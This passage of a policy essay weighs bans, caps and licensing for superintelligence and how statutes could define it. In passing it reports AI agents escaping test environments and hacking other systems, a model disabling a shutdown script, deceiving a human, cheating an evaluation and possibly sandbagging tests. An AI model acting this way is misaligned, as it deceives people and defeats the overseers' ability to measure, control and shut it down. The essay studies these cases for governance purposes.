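*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how much judgement this takes. It recasts the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a safety case, the kind of structured argument engineers use to justify running a hazardous plant. This one concludes that a nation should shut down its frontier AI development. The supporting claims include that existing techniques can reach superintelligence without hitting a barrier, and that a misaligned system would hide the problem until people had lost control. Each claim could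 be false, and LeCun would reject several of them.

A ban can rest on a much cruder estimate, however. To apply a cap of 1 percent, a regulator has to tell a project with a risk of 0.5 percent from one with a risk of 2 percent. A legislature considering a ban only has to judge whether the risk of the whole class is higher than it will accept. Every figure in the table except LeCun's is above 1 percent, so most of the disagreement among experts does not affect that judgment.

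A ban also sacrifices little if the forbidden projects are all similarly dangerous. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no technical solution for keeping control is in sight. If so, assessing projects one by one would waste effort, because none would pass. But if one laboratory found a much safer method, a ban would still stop it, while a cap would let it proceed and so reward the research. This is probably the best reason to prefer a cap, and it grows stronger as safety research improves.

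In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, treats progress in safety itself, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development as separate requirements for safety. A cap needs good evaluation of every project and enough restraint to stop those that fail, whereas a ban needs continuous restraint but evaluation mainly when lawmakers adopt it or consider lifting it.

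At that later point a conditional ban starts to resemble a cap. The 2025 statement requires scientists to agree that the work is safe, and to do so they must judge that p is low enough, which again requires a limit L. The burden of proof can then matter more than the choice between a ban and a cap. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any risk from 0.1 to 50 percent, and the limit is 1 percent. The project goes ahead if the regulator must show that it exceeds the limit, but stops, as it would under a ban, if the developer must show that it stays below.

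### Licensing with the burden on the developer

The licensing that Tegmark described would put this burden on developers. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* proposes the same for the most powerful systems. It also proposes that auditors check developers' precautions before any large training run, much as laboratories set up containment before handling dangerous germs.

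Aguirre's 2025 essay gives an example of how a government might introduce licensing. The United States would first ask companies to stop new training runs above 10²⁷ operations, then bring training under federal oversight and licensing within about a year. Aguirre also proposes a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model, roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100s. The training limit is 1,000 times the one in MIRI's draft, so much more development could continue during the pause.

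Some proposals ban some AI development and regulate the rest. Responding to speeches at the United Nations in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, urged every country to act immediately. He called for licensing that would make companies guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it, and again before they release it. A developer that satisfied the licensing authority could still build more capable systems. But Aguirre also demanded an outright halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence but pause other advanced AI only until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place, according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

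Like Tegmark's version, such licensing would not require lawmakers to define superintelligence. It also adds a review before development, which matters because a dangerous system could escape during testing, long before anyone wants to sell it.

The difficulty is the word "guarantee". To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs about 30,000 independent trials in realistic conditions without a single failure. Nobody can run such trials when one failure would be the catastrophe itself. Aircraft engineers reach failure rates of one in a billion by combining parts with measured failure rates and backups that fail independently, but a neural network has no such parts. If the authority takes "guarantee" literally, it will refuse every licence for the foreseeable future. If it accepts reasonable confidence instead,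 it must again estimate the probability of catastrophe.

Much would also depend on what happens if the authority can't reach a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an American framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. Under the kind of licence Aguirre wants, a project would stay on hold while its review was unfinished. Developers would then have as much reason to lobby for an easier test as to pay for safety research.

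## Is there a clear line between today's AI and superintelligence?

A licensing authority can put off defining superintelligence, but a court trying someone for building it would need a line that separates forbidden systems from the rest. The way AI improves does not provide one.

### Brilliant at some tasks, poor at others

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, and the proof was checked by machine. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. AI can now do some mathematics that no human had managed, but when the leading models tried ordinary work at Epoch AI, they still fell short of its standard for employees.

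Training explains much of the unevenness in AI's abilities, because it works best when a computer can check the result. Software can check a formal proof or run a piece of code thousands of times a day, but no one has an automatic way to check whether a research question was worth asking. OpenAI says that its systems can outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, but that they are also "spikey" and have serious weaknesses.

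Progress over time shows no obvious dividing line either. With successive releases, models have become able to finish longer tasks, but each release has looked much like a better version of the last. This pattern may not continue, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A sudden jump would make the line easier to see, but only after someone had crossed it.

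When abilities are this uneven, whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on which tasks experts choose. Suppose they agree on a list of 100 cognitive tasks, and a system beats the best human at 85 of them. It outperforms people at "most" tasks but not at "essentially all". If the experts then add 100 mathematical tasks and the system wins every one, its share rises to 92.5 percent, although the system hasn't changed.

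### What would a court have to find?

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined superintelligence in a US bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The table compares their definition with three from earlier sections.

| Text | Compared with | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better |
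| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Humanity as an opponent | Whatever destroying humanity requires | Enough to succeed |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Humans | Most domains or tasks | Equal is enough |

Bostrom wrote his definition for philosophy, and a court would struggle to apply it. The court would have to decide which domains are "of interest" and how much better than humans counts as "greatly". Chess ratings measure the gap between a program and the world champion, but political judgement has no comparable measure, and people don't even agree on which human is best at it.

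The Future of Life Institute defines "superintelligence" in the paragraph that introduces the statement, not in the call for a prohibition itself. This is a small problem, since courts often read a treaty's terms in the light of its preamble. A bigger problem is that "all humans" in the definition could mean each person separately or everybody together. Fortune (2025) took it to mean everybody together when it reported on the statement, describing AI that outperforms "the entirety of humanity" at most cognitive tasks. That reading would let development go much further before the ban applied, because a system could be better than every living physicist and still do worse than all of them working together.

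Developers' definitions can be even stricter. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes superintelligence in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) as going far beyond human performance at all tasks. If a law used that wording, a company could defend itself by finding one task at which its system was mediocre.

Under the presumption in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* about unauthorised work above the limits, a court would need to establish only the size of the training run and whether the developer had permission. It would not have to decide whether the system could destroy humanity. The definition would matter mainly for a project that stayed under the limits, perhaps by using a new method that needs few chips.

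The drafters also forbid activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. They compare this with the international protocol on blinding lasers, which bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people. That wording depends on the designer's purpose, whereas a laboratory could build a superintelligence by accident. Forbidding material advances makes the ban broad, and the drafters admit that their definition of AI itself may be too wide. They say someone should refine it so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers.

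S. 2938 defines a superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals in open-ended environments, can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and may be able to change or enhance its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". Because a system need only match human cognitive performance, the definition covers much of what other writers call AGI.

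It also covers AI that someone could "easily" modify to have all three. American gun law has a similar clause for weapons that an owner can "readily" restore to automatic fire, and in 1973 a federal appeals court applied it to a gun that needed about eight hours of work in a machine shop. Nobody has settled how much work would count as "easy" for an AI model. A skilled team might take an afternoon or six months to turn one into a far more capable agent.

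A lawyer could argue that some AI agents of late 2026 already meet much of this definition. They work on their own for hours, and in July OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. The defence would probably argue that the agents don't meet the "most domains" requirement, which expert witnesses could dispute at length.

S. 2938 would not ban superintelligence, so no court would have to decide where the line falls. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The department would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. A loose definition does little harm here because officials would use it to decide what to study. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the bill since the Senate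 sent it to committee in September 2025.

American courts could strike down a criminal statute that used the same wording, because they reject criminal laws too vague for people to know what they prohibit. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury because it left judges unsure how to estimate the risk and how much was too much. The court did not object to such phrases where a jury applies them to what a defendant actually did. A ban that depended on what a system "could plausibly" do in the future would be closer to the clause the court rejected.

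### Drawing the line at a level of capability

A legislature could avoid most of these adjectives by choosing a test and a score. The most serious attempt at such a scale is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose many co-authors include Tegmark and Bengio. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its method comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which draws on more than a century of test results to divide human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper adapts tests of these abilities for AI, groups them into ten domains and gives each domain a tenth of the total score, with 100 percent meaning AGI.

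| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

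GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, such as the gist of a story from last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues say the total score could mislead, because a system that learns nothing from one day to the next would be seriously impaired but could still score 90 percent. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

They also say that other weightings would be reasonable, and the choice greatly affects the score. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 percent each and the other seven domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74 percent instead of 57. If the legal limit were 70, the choice of weighting would determine whether its developer had committed a crime. Developers can also work around a system's weakness without fixing it. They compensate for poor long-term memory by feeding a model enormous amounts of text at once, so a model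 that scores zero for long-term memory may still do much of the work that normally requires it.

The scale has a more basic limitation for drawing a line at superintelligence, because it stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. GPT-5 already scores 10 out of 10 in mathematics, and a system that settles century-old conjectures couldn't score higher. The scale could help to enforce a ban on AGI, but it can't measure abilities above that level.

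Other schemes go higher. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the "Levels of AGI" that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which treat depth (how well a system performs specific tasks) separately from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). Separate ratings handle uneven abilities better than a single total does, since a chess program can be at the top in depth and near the bottom in breadth. The top level is for systems that outperform everyone, so examiners would have to write and mark tests that no human can pass. That is feasible for mathematics, where a computer can check the proof, but much harder for military strategy.

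### Drawing the line at an outcome

Campaigners often describe the AI they want to ban by what it might do, such as escape human control or cause human extinction. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, objects that a law has to apply before the harm occurs. If a law bans whatever leads to extinction, a court can't establish that someone has broken it until the extinction has happened.

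Hernandez accepts that ordinary law is full of vague terms. A court may confuse murder with manslaughter, which is tragic for the people involved, but society survives. Hernandez expects lawmakers to treat an AGI ban as a matter of product safety, with fines instead of prison. The European Union's AI Act already prohibits certain uses of AI this way, without stopping companies from developing the systems internally. Companies would then treat a vague ban as multinationals treat tax law, staying technically legal while defeating most of its purpose. A ban on AGI that companies avoid "80%" of the time would be useless.

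The objection is decisive against a law that applies only after the outcome has occurred, but weaker against one that forbids systems that could produce it, as the MIRI draft does. Courts routinely judge dangers that haven't yet caused harm, for example when they find that a car's brakes are defective although nobody has crashed. But engineers can test brakes on a track, whereas the conclusive test of whether people can control a superintelligence is to let one try to escape, which the law is meant to prevent.

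A law could also use smaller failures of control as its trigger. S. 2938 lists "loss-of-control" scenarios that the government should study, including an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that exceeds a word limit. A narrower trigger, such as breaking out of a test environment, would have applied to OpenAI's agents in July 2026, though nobody considers them superintelligent. Such incidents are a good reason to investigate a developer, but systems far below superintelligence can cause them, and a system clever enough to hide its escape might go unnoticed.

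### Drawing the line at a combination of traits

Aguirre would forbid only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. This fits the danger better than a line based on a total score. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be far better at it than any biologist, but it can't do anything else, and few people worry that it will seize power.

However, each trait is a matter of degree, so the legislature has to draw three lines. Because the ban applies only to systems with all three traits, a developer can avoid it by staying below the line on any one of them. If the law forbids systems that score at least 8 out of 10 on every trait, a company can still legally build one that scores 10 for generality, 10 for intelligence and 7.9 for autonomy.

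Autonomy would be the easiest to keep low on paper, because it depends partly on the software around a model. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when a programmer puts it in a loop that carries out its suggestions and reports the results back. A developer could sell the model without the loop, and a customer could quickly add it. The phrase "can easily be modified" in S. 2938 would cover such models, but it would also cover many whose developers never intended to build agents.

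As of late 2026, companies sell agents that are both fairly general and fairly autonomous. Most of the argument over these products would be about their intelligence, so the court would again have to measure capability.

### Drawing the line at an activity

Criminal law usually forbids conduct, and the obvious candidate here is recursive self-improvement. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests a bargain in which China would ban it and the United States would give China equal access to the world's supply of computer chips. Investigators could look for evidence in computer logs, internal messages and employee testimony while the work was under way, and nobody would have to decide how intelligent the resulting system was.

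AI already does part of the work of developing AI, and its share is rising gradually. At first, a programmer accepts a line of code that a model suggests. Then an agent runs an experiment that a researcher designed. Later the agent designs the experiment too, and eventually it may plan and train its successor. Hendrycks and colleagues draw their line at full automation, defining "recursive AI" as AI that can carry out the entire research and development cycle and create markedly more advanced AI "without human input".

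A rule requiring human involvement is clear enough to write into a statute, but very easy to evade. A company could have one employee approve every proposal without reading it. A law could instead require "meaningful" human involvement, but courts would then have to interpret "meaningful". Companies also have trouble fixing this line for themselves. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists changes that include a new threshold for the automation of AI research.

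A ban on this activity would also leave a gap, because human researchers with enough chips might reach superintelligence without handing the work to AI. That would probably take longer, giving people more time to notice what was happening. An activity is still the most promising of the four places to draw a line, since a court can establish what people did more reliably than what a machine might do. A ban on specific practices, such as letting AI agents start large training runs without a person's decision, would work better than a ban on "self-improvement" in general.

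### Can a test show what a system is able to do?

Hernandez would ban capabilities that come before catastrophe, such as replicating autonomously, acquiring resources on a large scale, or deceiving systematically. Inspectors would have to test for these capabilities, as they would for a score or a combination of traits.

A test gives reliable results only if the system does its best. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how easily monitors can catch AI agents misbehaving. It reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's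 *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, so the 96 percent figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 held back. Anthropic's own audits, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, come a little closer to such evidence. Investigators examined the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and in 43 percent of transcripts an AI judge connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Those audits concern conduct rather than ability, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed what the model did, or in which direction.

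Models can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The law firm CMS notes in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that AISI found some models do so when prompted to, but had seen no sign of models trying it spontaneously. That was in January 2026, several generations of models ago. In its August report, Anthropic still says its assessment could be wrong if its models have stronger hidden capabilities, or more awareness of tests, than it believes.

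A model would need to sandbag only a little to get under a legal limit. Suppose the law forbids any system that solves more than 80 percent of a set of tasks, and a model can solve 90 percent. If it deliberately fails one in eight of the tasks it could solve, it scores just under 79 percent and is legal. Its developer would have little reason to investigate the failures. In experiments where researchers taught a model to hide an ability, further training on a few good answers can bring the ability out, but nobody can be sure that this works on a system more capable than its examiners.

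Scores can also be too high. AISI has caught models cheating in its tests. In one case, a faulty setup had made a hacking task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. Once inspectors have ruled out cheating, a success proves ability, but a failure proves much less, so tests are better at showing that a system has crossed a line than that it is safely below it.

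### Sharp limits on gradual quantities

A natural reply is that the law routinely draws sharp lines through gradual quantities. People don't suddenly mature when they turn eighteen, and a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.079 percent is hardly safer than one at 0.081. Lawmakers choose a number anyway, because a somewhat arbitrary limit that everyone can apply is better than arguing over every case.

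Hernandez makes the same point with nuclear controls, which use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors assume that someone could make a bomb from these amounts. States are not free to do as they like with smaller amounts, but the figures show that officials can work with exact numbers in a dangerous field.

The reply is right that a ban could work without a natural boundary for superintelligence, but it doesn't show where to draw the line. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. American states lowered their blood alcohol limits for drivers from 0.10 to 0.08 percent after years of crash data, and they could learn from crashes because each one killed only a few people. For AI, there is no agreed quantity to measure and no record of how the danger rises with it, and the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe that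 the ban is meant to prevent.

A legislature can still set a limit under these conditions, but the limit has to be low. Suppose everyone accepted a scale of capability from 0 to 100, and experts knew only that the dangerous level was between 50 and 100, with every point equally likely. A limit of 75 would have a 50 percent chance of being too high. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the legislature would have to set the limit at 50.5. That would forbid almost everything in the uncertain range, including many systems that would have been harmless.

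That supports Ball's complaint that any workable definition would cover AI people want. It doesn't show that a ban is impossible to write, since a court could apply a limit of 50.5 as easily as one of 75. The MIRI drafters openly accept that their ban would cover some of this AI. Their limit on computing would forbid anyone to train a model like DeepSeek-R1 from scratch again. A Chinese company released that model in January 2025, and training it took about four times as many operations as the draft allows. Sanders and Casar also start well below superintelligence, with a list of precursor traits, some of which may describe AI that people already use.

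## Would a national statute outlaw only superintelligence, or AI already in use?

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, with the Senate version numbered S. 5493. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules for it.

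### How the definition changed

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defined superintelligence more broadly than the bill they introduced three weeks later. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two tests, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

| | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September, as Stan describes it |
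|---|---|---|
| First test: performance | Matches or exceeds humans, or someone could easily modify it to do so | Beats humans |
| First test: range | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Most domains or tasks |
| Second test | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

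The Associated Press story in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The change from matching people to exceeding them matters for AI already in use. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. AGI performs at about human level, so if Brockman was right, the September summary would have outlawed Astra on the day it came out. Under the later wording, prosecutors would have to show that Astra beats people at most tasks, which would be hard because GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

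### The precursor traits

That definition alone would probably leave every AI product of 2026 legal, but the bill also creates a class of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill as covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. Deployment includes internal use by the company that built the system.

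The first two traits below come from Schlangen, and the next three come from Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The last is an inference from the sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), which singles out subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous ability to be banned.

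- Automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- Getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- Deceiving humans
- Modifying its own functions
- Probably, subverting commands to shut down

Schlangen argues that the bill would therefore outlaw AI that the leading laboratories have already built, and relies mainly on the sponsors' words. In a September press release, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the listed traits.

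Hacking is the clearest case. According to the sponsors' announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged incidents in which their AI escaped control and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its incident in July. A prosecutor would have little need for an expert witness to prove that those models could hack.

The trait concerning AI research is more debatable. Schlangen cites METR's November study of Anthropic, which reported that the pace of progress had doubled and attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research. He concedes that people could dispute whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates the work, but the bill also covers a capacity to "automate" it, and "greatly" does not qualify that word. A developer could answer that "automate" means automating the whole process, which no model on the market can do. A court might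 accept that, but it would still have to decide whether doubling the pace is a great acceleration, and a ruling that it is not would be odd.

Deception is the broadest trait. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Any chatbot that can play a liar in a story can deceive to some degree. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, partly by bluffing, can too.

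For weapons, it is unclear how much help counts, since even a chemistry textbook helps a little. Anthropic and OpenAI have put extra safeguards on their strongest models since 2025 because they could not rule out that a model would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Those safeguards might not satisfy the bill, which refers to a "capacity", because a model trained to refuse such requests can still have the knowledge, and users sometimes find ways around the refusals.

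Whether current models modify their own functions depends on the meaning of "functions". Agents already rewrite their own instructions and build themselves new tools, but they don't normally alter their own parameters while they work. As for shutdown, the research group Palisade found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even when instructed to let it run. This happened in a minority of trials, but the bill applies to a system that displays a trait, and the quoted passages don't say how often the system must display it.

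So Schlangen is right about the literal text. It would make the leading models of late 2026 illegal because they can hack and deceive, and probably also because they speed up AI research. A defence lawyer's best argument would rest on the phrase "could lead to". If a trait counts only in a form that brings superintelligence closer, the poker program and a chatbot that tells a white lie are both legal. That argument would be a much weaker defence for a model that helps to build its successor.

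Congress could fix part of this problem by specifying how much of each trait an AI must have to be banned. For example, it might ban only AI that can carry out the entire research cycle without people, the threshold Hendrycks and colleagues use. But the law would then apply later, perhaps when there was little time left to enforce it.

### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The temporary pause has a much clearer boundary. Stan reports, from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, that it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Ten thousand H100s at peak speed would reach that figure in under 12 days. The threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and equal to the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

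The pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Nobody can say how long that would take. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it consisted largely of existing agencies. A department for AI would need to hire experts whom the laboratories pay extremely well. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who favoured the industry could shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

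After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. This resembles the licensing Tegmark and Aguirre have proposed. But the charter system is hard to reconcile with the permanent ban on precursor traits. The department could approve only a system with none of the six traits, and no one has built a frontier model that lacks one of them, the ability to deceive.

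The sponsors' summary offers a partial solution, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities as well as the destruction of any superintelligence. But removing a capability is difficult. Developers can train a model not to use it, but it often returns after a little further training. Some dangerous capabilities are also hard to separate from useful ones, since deceiving people requires much the same capabilities as understanding them.

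A person who violates the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the corporate death penalty, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution through the loss of its charter.

These penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which Reason counts as another fault. In American criminal law, people act recklessly if they know of a substantial risk and take it anyway without justification. This standard is sensible for superintelligence itself, because a laboratory might produce one while trying to build something weaker, and a law that required intent would spare its managers even if their staff had warned them. Combined with the precursor traits, though, the standard would expose many people to penalties. An engineer who has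 read the published safety tests knows that the company's model can deceive. The ban on possession would, on its face, cover a student who has downloaded a free model and a safety researcher who keeps a deceptive one to study it.

If nearly every AI company were breaking the law, prosecutors would charge only some of them, and an administration could use that discretion to punish a company it dislikes.

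### Objections and answers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says the bill covers too much research, guarantees that the country falls behind, and is naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, which would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". He also thinks it concentrates on hypothetical dangers at the expense of current ones. However, he told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he can see a case for a temporary pause, even one lasting years.

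Marcus wrote on 3 September, before the sponsors published the bill. The narrower definition answers part of his complaint about breadth, but the precursor traits strengthen it. His point about permanence still applies. He prefers Aguirre's wording, which would let companies build more capable general systems once they had demonstrated "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could align and control them. That wording would reward companies for meeting the standard. Under the bill, a company that solved alignment would still have to persuade Congress to change the law.

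The advantage of a ban that only Congress can lift is that repealing a famous statute takes a public vote, whereas a company can quietly lobby a small agency for years until the standard of "high assurance" slips. How much this matters depends on how soon anyone is likely to meet Aguirre's standard. If it takes decades, the two rules forbid nearly the same things in the meantime.

Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Casar responded, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he too expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs. The pause does exempt anything trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But the ban on precursor traits has no such threshold in the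 passages that Reason quotes, so on this point Castro's worry is better founded than Casar allows.

The sponsors have a stronger argument that companies should not set their own limits. In their announcement, they quote promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models if the dangers exceeded the safeguards, and complain that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Casar said that letting firms decide based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He is right that drug makers and airlines can't do this, but their regulators set conditions for approval and seldom ban a whole class of product.

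Several people who work at the laboratories endorsed the bill, even though it could close their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, expects the current path to end in an existential catastrophe. Both statements concern superintelligence, and neither mentions the traits that would make existing models illegal.

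Even some AI safety campaigners did not fully support the proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### The bill's prospects, and a ban on self-improvement alone

Neither chamber of Congress had passed the bill by early December 2026. Fortune considered it unlikely to pass from the start, because Republicans controlled Congress and lawmakers could not agree on far milder rules. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

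President Trump opposes the bill and has also made its key term more confusing. In September he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and the White House has since held a "super intelligence" competition for children, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order would make little legal difference, because a court would apply the bill's own definition. But to voters, a ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on the chatbots on their phones.

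The sponsors have not given up. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to slow advanced AI, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 1 December 2026). In November he had also begun to argue for a narrower ban. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on that alone should be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. The ban would apply until people had the technology under better control.

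Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had announced a similar plan in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for violations, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary and part of a larger package of AI rules. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expressed some sympathy for the idea, writing that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of fully unconstrained self-improvement.

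A ban of this kind would leave existing chatbots alone, whatever their capabilities, as long as their makers did not use them to develop their successors. It would also expire or change as safeguards appeared, which answers Marcus's objection to a permanent ban. But it still needs a definition. When the podcast's host asked Casar how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which, Reason notes, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. If the skinny bill borrowed the first precursor trait, it would forbid any model that could automate AI research, even one that people use only to write tax software. A statute that named particular acts, such as unapproved training runs, would avoid that problem. It would also, presumably by design, interfere with how the leading laboratories work now.

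### The British proposal

ControlAI leads the campaign for a domestic ban in Britain. By December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 MPs and peers to support binding rules for the most powerful AI, a much weaker demand than a ban. The bill to outlaw superintelligence followed in September 2026. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act immediately instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

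The British bill did not come from the government, and such bills seldom become law unless ministers give them time for debate. If one passed, loose wording would carry less legal risk than in the United States, because British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. They do, however, tend to interpret an ambiguous criminal offence in the defendant's favour.

In practice, a UK statute would mainly affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Its researchers there would have to stop any forbidden work, but Google could continue it in California.

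## How would an international treaty work, and could violations be detected?

MIRI's treaty drafters estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more powerful AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore starts with a deal between the two leading powers and extends it to everyone else. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote it in November 2025 as an example for governments to adapt.

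### A council of two

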